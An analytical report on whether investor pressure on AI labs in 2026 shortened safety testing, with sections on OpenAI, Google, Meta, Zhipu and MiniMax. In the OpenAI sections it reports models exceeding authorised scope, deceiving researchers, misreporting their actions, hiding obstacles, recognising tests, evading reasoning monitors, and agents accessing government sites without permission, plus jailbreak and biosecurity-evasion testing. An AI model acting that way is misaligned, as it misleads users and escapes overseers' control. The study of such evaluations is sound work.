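The caution may also have had reasons other than money. Amodei had argued since September that AI was improving dangerously fast, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on the day he published his second essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also notes growing criticism of the company from AI safety campaigners who had once been among its closest allies.

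There is little sign that Anthropic expected investors to withdraw. EconoTimes reported that the S&P 500 was heading for its sixth consecutive loss on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, but the company had already set its price by then, and buyers were still eager for its shares. Anthropic's share price then rose on the news of the pause, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay, or to one at a lab with less cash.

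## OpenAI in autumn 2026: a difficult fundraising and a cancelled model

While Anthropic sold shares to the public for a record sum, OpenAI sought money from private investors in the autumn of 2026 and had not completed a $20 billion round by the start of December. In the same months it released a flagship model, dropped the next one after poor results in safety tests, and released another. This is the closest case so far to a direct test of how a leading lab treats safety when its investors hesitate. The order of events affects how to interpret it, since OpenAI dropped the model about a month before it lowered its fundraising target.

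| Date in 2026 | Money | Models and safety |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Sam Altman rules out an IPO in 2026 | |
| 15–16 September | Newspapers report talks about a new funding round | |
| Week of 21 September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
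| 3 October | | A former OpenAI safety employee criticises its culture |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | Outside testers receive GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 29 October | Alphabet's shares have their worst day on record | |
| By 31 October | OpenAI cuts its target from $30 billion to $20 billion | |
| 6 November | OpenAI has reportedly raised $11 billion | Outside testers receive updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra |
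| 12 November | OpenAI has reportedly raised $15 billion | |
| 17 November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 30 November | | OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits on AI capability |
| 1 December | The round is still open, and OpenAI expects its IPO in the first half of 2027 | |
| 4 December | | Anthropic responds to the proposal |

### How far the funding window narrowed

OpenAI had no trouble raising money at the start of 2026. In February it announced a $110 billion investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion with it (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026).

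*OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors approached OpenAI in September and offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, and pointed to growing demand for its coding tool, Codex, and to its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. This is unusually clear evidence that a lab uses new models to justify a higher price to investors. One person familiar with the talks said the extra money could let OpenAI delay its IPO by one or two quarters.

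OpenAI settled on a plan to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but market conditions then worsened. *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) describes how fears about debt hit "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI data centres, in early October. In the last week of the month, Alphabet reported that it was losing more cash, and its shares fell about 12% in a day. Other companies were also seeking large sums that week. SpaceX closed $40 billion of loans, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. Anthropic's S-1 showed positive cash flow, which made OpenAI look even weaker.

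By 31 October, OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had raised $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the round was still incomplete on 1 December and that OpenAI was keeping it open for more investors. It attributes the lower targets to disappointing investor interest. Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026) credits the news of the extension to the Financial Times.

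*OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2026) calls this the first time OpenAI has struggled to raise money. Funding was still available, though, and even the reduced valuation was slightly above what investors had offered in September and about 50% above the February valuation.

Blakeley also cites a Financial Times figure of about $13.5 billion for OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter. At that rate, $20 billion would cover about four and a half months of losses. OpenAI probably wasn't about to run out of cash, because operating losses usually include some non-cash expenses and it had announced the $110 billion only nine months earlier. But it doesn't publish its accounts, so outsiders can't calculate how long its cash would last.

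The lower valuation mattered less than the smaller sum. For $20 billion, investors would get about 1.6% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and 1.4% at $1.4 trillion, so the cut made existing shareholders give up roughly another 0.2% of the company. A new model that raised the valuation by 5% would have saved them only about $1 billion in this round. Anthropic, which raised nearly $118 billion in November, would have gained $5.9 billion from a 5% higher share price. OpenAI therefore had little reason to rush out a model just to get a better price, but it had a much stronger reason if some investors would not have invested at all without one.

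### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026). When OpenAI launched it in September, the company promoted it as its most capable and most aligned model, meaning the most likely to behave as its makers and users intend. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its permissions. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the finished product, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

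OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model carries out without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But in internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within the authorised scope of a task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

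Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying when blocked can finish more work, but it is also more likely to look for a way around a restriction. If it leaves the workaround out of its report, the user may never find out.

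News reports disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or delayed it. NPR reported a delay, while *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release. OpenAI's next flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model is a repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra, the difference between a cancellation and a delay is mostly in the model's name.

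Either way, the cancellation was a smaller loss for OpenAI than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 25 days, so customers already had a strong new model. OpenAI also continued with the rest of the 6.1 series, and four weeks later it published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to launch the cancelled model.

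Still, the decision goes against the prediction that a lab hurries when it is raising money. OpenAI was using its latest models to argue for a higher valuation, and a better model in October would have strengthened its case.

One likely reason for holding back the model is that an accident would have done OpenAI unusual harm at that time. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Its president, Greg Brockman, was due at the White House the day after the announcement, when the labs signed their safety accord with President Trump. Investors and politicians would have had good reason to be angry if OpenAI had released a model it knew was worse at staying within its task and that model had then broken into a computer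 system. In the earlier worked example, doubling the expected loss from accidents lengthens the best testing time from 3.1 to 4.6 weeks.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the model. A business that leaves an agent to work alone needs it to stay within its task and report honestly, and OpenAI had just promoted GPT-6 Astra on that basis. Tsoy's model suggests that labs have an incentive to fix faults their customers notice. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that customers are unlikely to notice, such as a rare route to a biological weapon.

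None of these reasons involves an expected downturn. On 28 September, neocloud and Alphabet shares had not yet fallen, and investors had recently offered OpenAI money at a much higher valuation than in February. OpenAI's managers may have expected a downturn, but no public statement from the time shows that they did. The cancellation shows that a lab can hold back a model while raising money, but GPT-6.2 is better evidence of how OpenAI behaved once investors had begun to hesitate.

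### Three weeks of outside tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI hasn't published the full length of its evaluation window for GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one outside group's tests, which examined whether the model could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

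The window was therefore 22 days counted from SecureBio's first access, or 11 days counted from the launch candidates. All the versions SecureBio tested used the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards, so 22 days is a reasonable minimum for the time between a model being ready to test and its release.

SecureBio made its most important finding in the first few days. In one of its tests, it asks a model to help get a dangerous genetic sequence past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. OpenAI defends against this by training the model to refuse and by running separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. With the classifiers switched off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

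After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request from the start, so ordinary users would probably have been blocked anyway. But attackers can sometimes get around classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals matter as well.

These tests began a few days before news broke that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target, and ended about two weeks after. Nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that OpenAI shortened the tests or restricted access as investors became harder to find. OpenAI also provided a version of the model without biological safeguards, which let SecureBio measure what the model could do if every defence failed. Outside testers often complain of limited access, and OpenAI could easily have saved money by withdrawing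 SecureBio's access.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. SecureBio tested only for biological dangers, not the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also tested GPT-6 Astra, but its report on GPT-6.2 gives no dates for that work, so the lengths of the two tests can't be compared. METR's work on o3 took 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source, which suggests that outside testers had about as long in the autumn of 2026 as in the boom of 2025. But that comparison is between different groups testing for different dangers.

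OpenAI also had only four days to consider SecureBio's final report before the release, which might have been too few if the report had contained a surprise. But OpenAI had received the main finding in an interim report 18 days before the release and had acted on it. The interim report may have improved safety more than a few extra days with the final report would have.

The mid-November release date doesn't show whether money mattered, because competition with Anthropic would explain it just as well. OpenAI still had about $5 billion to raise, which could be a reason to hurry, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also became available at around the same time. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI emphasised that the new models use less output to complete demanding tasks and cost businesses less. A lab with large losses has reason to want models that are cheaper to run. A shortage of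 money could therefore influence which models a lab builds without changing how long it tests them, although OpenAI must have started work on GPT-6.2 before investors lost interest.

### Whether OpenAI fixed the faults

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, whereas the card for GPT-4o had appeared almost three months after launch. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card's main findings compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra. This makes it harder to tell how much OpenAI had improved.

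| Fault in GPT-6.1 Astra | What the card reports about GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|
| Worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised task | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents at work |
| Worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work |

OpenAI therefore seems to have largely fixed the tendency to exceed instructions, but only partly fixed the dishonest reporting. The comparison on reporting is inexact, because failing to mention an obstacle is different from hiding an unauthorised action. Both mislead the user, but the first usually has less serious consequences.

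The GPT-6.2 card has a separate section on "blocker deception", which appears to cover this kind of omission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, also has a section with that name, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from early September does not. OpenAI seems to have started reporting on this problem separately around the time it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes the fault easier to track across models.

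In September, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. In November, after investors had hesitated, it released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar respect. Financial pressure may have lowered OpenAI's standards, or GPT-6.2 may have been only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra while GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse. Deciding between these explanations would require all three models' scores on the same tests, but the public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation don't include its scores.

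Other results were mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It adjusted what the models refuse, but Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests are becoming less reliable while models become more capable, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That seems right, and it also means that three weeks of testing may reveal less in 2026 than it did in 2025.

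GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how much a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI said it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both GPT-6.2 models. If so, it strengthened its safeguards after the fundraising ran into trouble, but it didn't say what they cost.

OpenAI did disclose, in the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, that it monitors the model for misaligned behaviour "with significant compute cost" whenever customers use it with tools, such as a web browser or a company's software. A test before release costs money once, but the cost of monitoring grows with every customer. Monitoring is therefore more tempting to cut than the evaluation window, particularly if investors withdraw while customers keep buying. A lab could monitor half as much use without announcing it, and its release dates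 and testing times would stay the same.

### Was safety an excuse for weak demand?

Altman gave safety as a reason for postponing the IPO. He told Fortune in September that "given everything happening with safety," it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public," and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. He was referring to the public alarm after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly.

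Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, considers those fears valid but wonders whether executives find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than present concerns. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and would now have to wait longer for a chance to sell their shares on the stock market.

What happened next gives the suspicion some support. Anthropic went public two months later, even though Coxon's criticism was aimed at it more directly, so public alarm about safety didn't make an IPO impossible. The difference in the companies' losses may have mattered more. Anthropic lost $567 million from operations in the third quarter, while OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. OpenAI would have had to publish its losses in an S-1 and explain to investors how they would end.

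On the other hand, demand for OpenAI's shares didn't look weak when Altman spoke. Within days, newspapers reported that investors had approached the company with an offer at $1.2 trillion. The disappointing interest became public only in late October. Altman also didn't claim that safety was the only reason, since he said OpenAI would also wait to go public until the business was ready.

Altman's remark therefore can't show whether OpenAI expected a downturn. A company that feared one would normally try to sell shares before it came, as Anthropic did, but OpenAI put off its sale. The delay suggests that OpenAI expected funding to remain available into 2027, or thought a public offering in 2026 would go badly. In the second case, it would have been worried about its own appeal to investors rather than the market as a whole.

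OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that it took safety seriously than anything Altman said about the IPO. A company gives up little by postponing a share sale for safety reasons if the sale would have been difficult anyway, whereas withholding an improved model from paying customers is a real sacrifice, even if OpenAI replaced it within weeks.

### David Robinson's account of constant launches

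Five days after OpenAI cancelled the model, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had recently resigned after three and a half years at the company. Robinson had helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next," according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

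Robinson objected mainly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson wanted safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, because AI's capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to control them.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." OpenAI had done both in the previous two weeks.

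The two accounts are compatible, because a company can stop a model that fails its tests and still launch others too quickly. Between 3 September and 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, launched Sol and Luna, updated those two, published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra and launched GPT-6.2. It made an announcement roughly every 19 days, and the staff who write system cards had to report on each one. The cancellation removed one launch from this schedule but did not obviously slow the rest.

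Robinson was well placed to observe OpenAI and, unlike the sources for many earlier accounts of its tests, is named. But Robinson blamed a fast-moving culture, and Reuters quotes nothing from the essay about investors or a shortage of money. Robinson also worked at OpenAI during the boom years of 2024 and 2025, when the company could raise almost any sum it wanted. The essay therefore supports the view that OpenAI was already rushing before its fundraising became difficult. It can't show whether the difficulty made things worse, because Robinson had left before the October sell-off.

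### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, while the funding round was still open, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a lab could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

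Such limits need a common measure of how capable a model is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a one-in-ten chance to the word that comes next, its perplexity is about 10. Models with lower perplexity predict text better and tend to be more capable in other ways.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He warned that limiting it would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which improves models by rewarding them for completing tasks. A lab could then stay under the limit while its agents kept getting better at working alone,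 the ability that had caused OpenAI trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra.

There is no direct evidence that a shortage of money prompted OpenAI's proposal. A financial motive is possible, because Anthropic had just raised far more money and could spend more on its next models, and a limit that applied to everyone would make that advantage less valuable. But a limit could also hurt OpenAI's fundraising, since a valuation of $1.25 trillion depends on investors believing that its models will keep improving and bring in far more revenue.

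The dates also count against money as the main explanation. By late September, before OpenAI lowered its fundraising target, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Amodei called for one the same month, when Anthropic had plenty of money, so a lab's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it is short of money.

A shortage of money might have more effect on whether a lab keeps to such an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such pacing is harder to sustain when firms may not survive for long or can hide their progress. If labs can game the measure, as Kaplan fears, the most tempted could be a lab that needs to show investors a better model before its cash runs out.

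## Google, Meta, Zhipu and MiniMax: labs with deep pockets and labs with short runways

If fear of a downturn shortens safety tests, companies that can pay for AI out of their own profits should test for longer than labs that could run out of cash. Google and Meta earn large profits from other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, lose money every month and had to tell investors how fast they were spending cash. The four labs' records don't fit this prediction, but the labs publish too little about their tests to rule out the theory.

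### How Google and Meta pay for AI

Google pays for its AI work mainly out of profits from advertising and cloud computing. Meta has the advertising profits but no comparable cloud business, which S&P Global, a credit rating agency, considers a weakness. According to Ma, S&P pointed out that Meta's competitors can rent out their data centres to businesses and AI labs, while Meta has to earn its money back through better advertising and new apps. But some of Google's cloud income comes from labs such as Anthropic that could struggle to pay in a downturn.

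Investors lost some confidence in both companies at the end of October 2026. The day after Alphabet's record fall in share price, S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative but kept the rating at AA-, the fourth-highest grade. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) explains that a negative outlook means S&P might lower the rating within two years, not that it is about to.

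S&P expects Meta to spend more cash than its business brings in for three years in a row:

| Year | Meta's capital spending | Cash left after capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $140 billion | −$22 billion |
| 2027 | More than $225 billion | −$71 billion |
| 2028 | $252 billion | −$39 billion |

The shortfall totals $132 billion, and the $95 billion Meta plans to raise by selling shares would cover about 70% of it. Meta has also promised $355.7 billion in future lease payments, according to 金融界's *标普将Meta评级展望调至负面，维持AA-评级并称其AI创收能力弱于同行* (2026). Largely because of these leases, S&P thinks Meta's debt could rise from 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to 1.1 times in 2027. S&P might lower the rating if the ratio stayed above 1 and Meta was still losing cash after 2028. Meta disagrees with the assessment.

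Meta is still a long way from running out of money. EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta's AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026) puts its third-quarter cash flow at −$2.12 billion, which is small for a company of its size. Cutting safety tests would do almost nothing for its credit rating. If Meta spent $100 million a year on testing, which is a guess, that would be less than 0.1% of its 2026 capital spending.

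S&P said it was unclear when new products such as Meta's Muse apps would earn more than they cost, and Meta could still respond to investors' doubts by releasing its next model early. It could also lease fewer data centres, which would leave less compute to share between products, research and testing. By early December it was too soon to tell whether Meta or Google had done either, since a model released in November would have been close to finished before the sell-off.

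### Rich companies with poor safety reports

A company can be slow to report on safety even when it has plenty of money. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model card, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model. The tests may have been as long as usual, but people were using the model before outsiders could check the results. Alphabet was highly profitable, so fear of a downturn is an unlikely explanation for the delay, and competition is a better one.

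Google reportedly delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, which fits the theory because a company with other income can afford to wait. But labs also delay models that perform badly or that they don't have enough chips to run. The delay would be evidence of caution only if Google used the time for safety work.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* judged it to be some months behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The model scored best on the Center's own test of political manipulation because its answers to controversial questions were the most consistent. That result does not show how long Meta tested the model for more serious dangers.

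The Future of Life Institute doesn't give richer companies higher safety grades. In July 2026, it graded Meta below Anthropic and OpenAI, which depended far more on investors.

SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5 the month after the company's $75 billion IPO. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the division may have broken California law by not publishing the required transparency reports with the model. The reports cost very little to write compared with $75 billion, so lack of money can't have been the reason.

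### How long Zhipu and MiniMax could last

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, sells access to its GLM models mainly to businesses and programmers. MiniMax is better known for consumer apps, including a video generator and Talkie, an app for chatting with virtual characters. Before going public, both companies estimated how much cash they used each month. The table shows how many months the money they had would last at that rate.

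| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Money available before listing | 8.94 billion yuan (October 2025) | $1.05 billion (September 2025) |
| Cash used per month | 327 million yuan | $27.9 million |
| Runway without the listing | 27 months | 37 months |
| Expected proceeds after costs | HK$4.17 billion (about 3.8 billion yuan) | $490 million |
| Runway with the listing | About 39 months | About 55 months |

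MiniMax reported its cash and spending in its draft prospectus. The expected proceeds for Zhipu come from Qi in the *South China Morning Post*, and those for MiniMax come from *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025). The results for Zhipu agree with *China's AI firms tread treacherous path to profit* (Mak, 2026), which puts its runway at just over two years before the sale and a little over three years after it.

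Zhipu's 8.94 billion yuan includes bank credit it had not yet used. At the end of June 2025, its cash and all its other short-term assets came to only 3.7 billion yuan, or about 11 months of spending. Most of the difference must have come from bank credit or from new investment over the summer. Zhipu's runway was therefore long partly because banks and investors were still willing to supply money, and they would be less willing in a downturn.

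Zhipu used 68% more cash per month in the first half of 2025 than in 2024. If its monthly spending had risen by the same proportion again, the money would have lasted about 16 months instead of 27.

The companies' headline losses, however, make them look closer to failure than they were. MiniMax lost 12.76 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 539 million, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Most of that loss existed only on paper, because accounting rules required MiniMax to count some of its investors' shares as debt, which grew as the company became more valuable. Without such changes, it lost 1.92 billion yuan.

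Even 27 months is a long time in this industry. Zhipu now releases a new version of its main model roughly every two months, so it could have released about a dozen before its money ran out. In the economic models, a lab has a strong reason to rush when it could lose its funding within weeks. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was near that point, so comparing them with Google and Meta is a weak test of how a desperate lab behaves.

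### Why they listed so early

Zhipu and MiniMax may have had more reason to fear losing investors than running out of cash. Mak explains that companies with losses like theirs would once have seemed too young for the stock market. They listed because private money was getting harder to raise. Foreign investment in China had fallen sharply, especially from the United States, and the Chinese government was directing its funds towards industries such as chips and aerospace. Since January 2025, US rules have also banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others.

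The shortage of private money came from politics and not from a competitor's better model, so this case is close to the best kind of evidence for separating the effect of fearing a downturn from the effect of rivalry. But neither lab has published how long it tested its models before and after the shortage began, so the effect on testing can't be measured.

Both labs responded by selling shares before they needed the money, much as Anthropic did later in the year. An investor quoted in Jiemian News' *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* thought Zhipu listed because it was using cash quickly and because investors saw its coding models as strong. MiniMax's public offering was 1,848 times oversubscribed, according to Caixin Global (2026).

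Caixin Global (2026) reported that five months after its listing, Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. That would cover almost four more years of losses at the rate of the first half of 2026. MiniMax was also considering a mainland listing. By June both labs had raised their prices because demand was strong and they were short of computing power, although Mak had expected in January that competition would stop Zhipu from doing so. So for much of 2026 they had money but not enough chips, and a chip shortage can also limit safety testing.

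### Releases before and after the listings

Zhipu released GLM-4.7 on 22 December 2025 and opened its share sale on 30 December. MiniMax released M2.1 on 23 December and opened its share sale on 31 December. Economic models predict this kind of bunching when labs know when they will need to impress investors.

The timing has other possible explanations. The two labs compete directly, so one may have hurried to keep up with the other. The end of the year may also have been a deadline in itself, since drug regulators rush decisions in December too, and they have no shares to sell. Zhipu had released GLM-4.5 in July and GLM-4.6 in September, so another version by the end of the year fit its earlier pace.

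Zhipu's releases did not slow down after it raised more money. If a short runway had been causing it to hurry, they should have. From GLM-4.5 to GLM-4.7, new versions came about two and a half months apart. Between the listing and August 2026, Zhipu released four more (GLM-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3), about two months apart. MiniMax also kept up its pace at first, releasing M2.5 in February, seven weeks after M2.1.

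One reason could be that going public replaced one group of demanding investors with another. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's official name, presents the frequent updates from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5 to shareholders as an achievement. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) goes further and argues that what matters is which company can keep releasing better models faster and more cheaply. It reports that research and development spending rose 34% from a year earlier, while revenue grew fivefold.

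In the same document, Zhipu says that "when the industry cooled, we did not pause model iteration", a rare statement about how a lab behaved in bad times. It suggests that Zhipu would try to keep releasing models through a downturn. But the company wrote this after the fact to reassure shareholders, and didn't say whether testing continued at the same level.

The time between releases is also a poor guide to the time spent on testing. GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu made it with a month of further training. A lab can produce such updates quickly without cutting any tests, although it then has less time to test each one.

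Zhipu let the public do some of the testing of GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model, by putting it on two platforms for programmers under the name Ox-Alpha before officially announcing it. In six days the model processed more than 62 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Such a trial shows how well a model works and can uncover common faults, but if the model had a dangerous ability, thousands of people would already have had access to it. Counting the days from the trial to the official release as evaluation time would therefore overstate how long the evaluation lasted.

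### What the two Chinese labs report about safety

Zhipu's interim results include tests that would appear in an American lab's system card, but they present high scores as good news. Zhipu reported that its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of skill at finding software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also completed 130 tasks on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use such flaws to attack a system. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of similar abilities, while Zhipu wants to sell them to companies that need to find their own weaknesses. Zhipu therefore has a financial reason to measure its model's hacking skill, but the scores don't show how well it prevents misuse.

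Before Zhipu's listing, its GLM-4.5 also had one of the lowest rates of made-up answers on a public ranking. Customers care about this kind of reliability, so Tsoy's model suggests that a lab would protect this form of safety even when money is short.

The best evidence of safety work at MiniMax is its response to California's chatbot rules, which were introduced in January 2026, the month MiniMax listed, and include special protections for children. MiniMax told investors that it was adding the required warnings and safety features to Talkie, and that it expected to finish by the end of 2025 at modest extra cost. The legal deadline seems to have led a company that was losing money to spend on safety, though MiniMax had over three years of runway and could easily afford it.

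Legal trouble can hurt a small lab much more than a large one. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax for copyright infringement by its video generator. MiniMax put the worst case at $75 million, almost three months of its cash use. At its 2026 rate, Meta would spend that much on data centres and equipment in under five hours.

### Comparing the four labs

The next table counts only each lab's main new models, not smaller updates such as GLM-4.6. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index, which came out shortly before Zhipu and MiniMax went public.

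| Lab | Runway | Time between main models | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No fixed limit | 8 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3) | C |
| Meta | No fixed limit | Unclear, as it moved from Llama to Muse | D |
| Zhipu | 27 months, then 39 | 7 months (GLM-4.5 to GLM-5) | D |
| MiniMax | 37 months, then 55 | 4 months (M1 to M2) | Not graded |

Zhipu got the same grade as Meta, whose profits could have covered Zhipu's expenses many times over. Zhipu took almost as long between main models as Google, and longer than MiniMax, which had more runway. But Zhipu looks far faster than Google if every numbered version counts, so a researcher could get either result by choosing what to call a major release.

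Several other differences between the labs could hide an effect of money or create the appearance of one. For example, China requires companies to assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public, but these checks focus on banned content. A Chinese lab could spend weeks on them without testing for the dangers that American system cards cover.

Zhipu and MiniMax have also released many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and change them. A lab can't withdraw such a model or monitor how people use it, which gives it more reason to test thoroughly before release. But outsiders can study the model afterwards, and the lab may leave some of the testing to them.

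Labs behind the frontier have less reason to run long tests for new dangers, because similar models are already in use. This is true of Meta and the Chinese labs, and could explain why Meta and Zhipu have similar grades despite their different finances. If so, Google is better compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, because all three have released models at or near the frontier, though they are funded differently.

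The grades depend partly on what labs choose to publish. American labs have faced years of pressure from journalists, campaigners and, more recently, state laws to publish system cards. Zhipu and MiniMax have faced less of this pressure, but the Hong Kong stock exchange made them reveal more about their cash than OpenAI ever has. As a result, they have the best public figures on runway and some of the worst public records on testing. A stock exchange could help by requiring AI companies to report the dates of their safety tests along with their monthly cash use.
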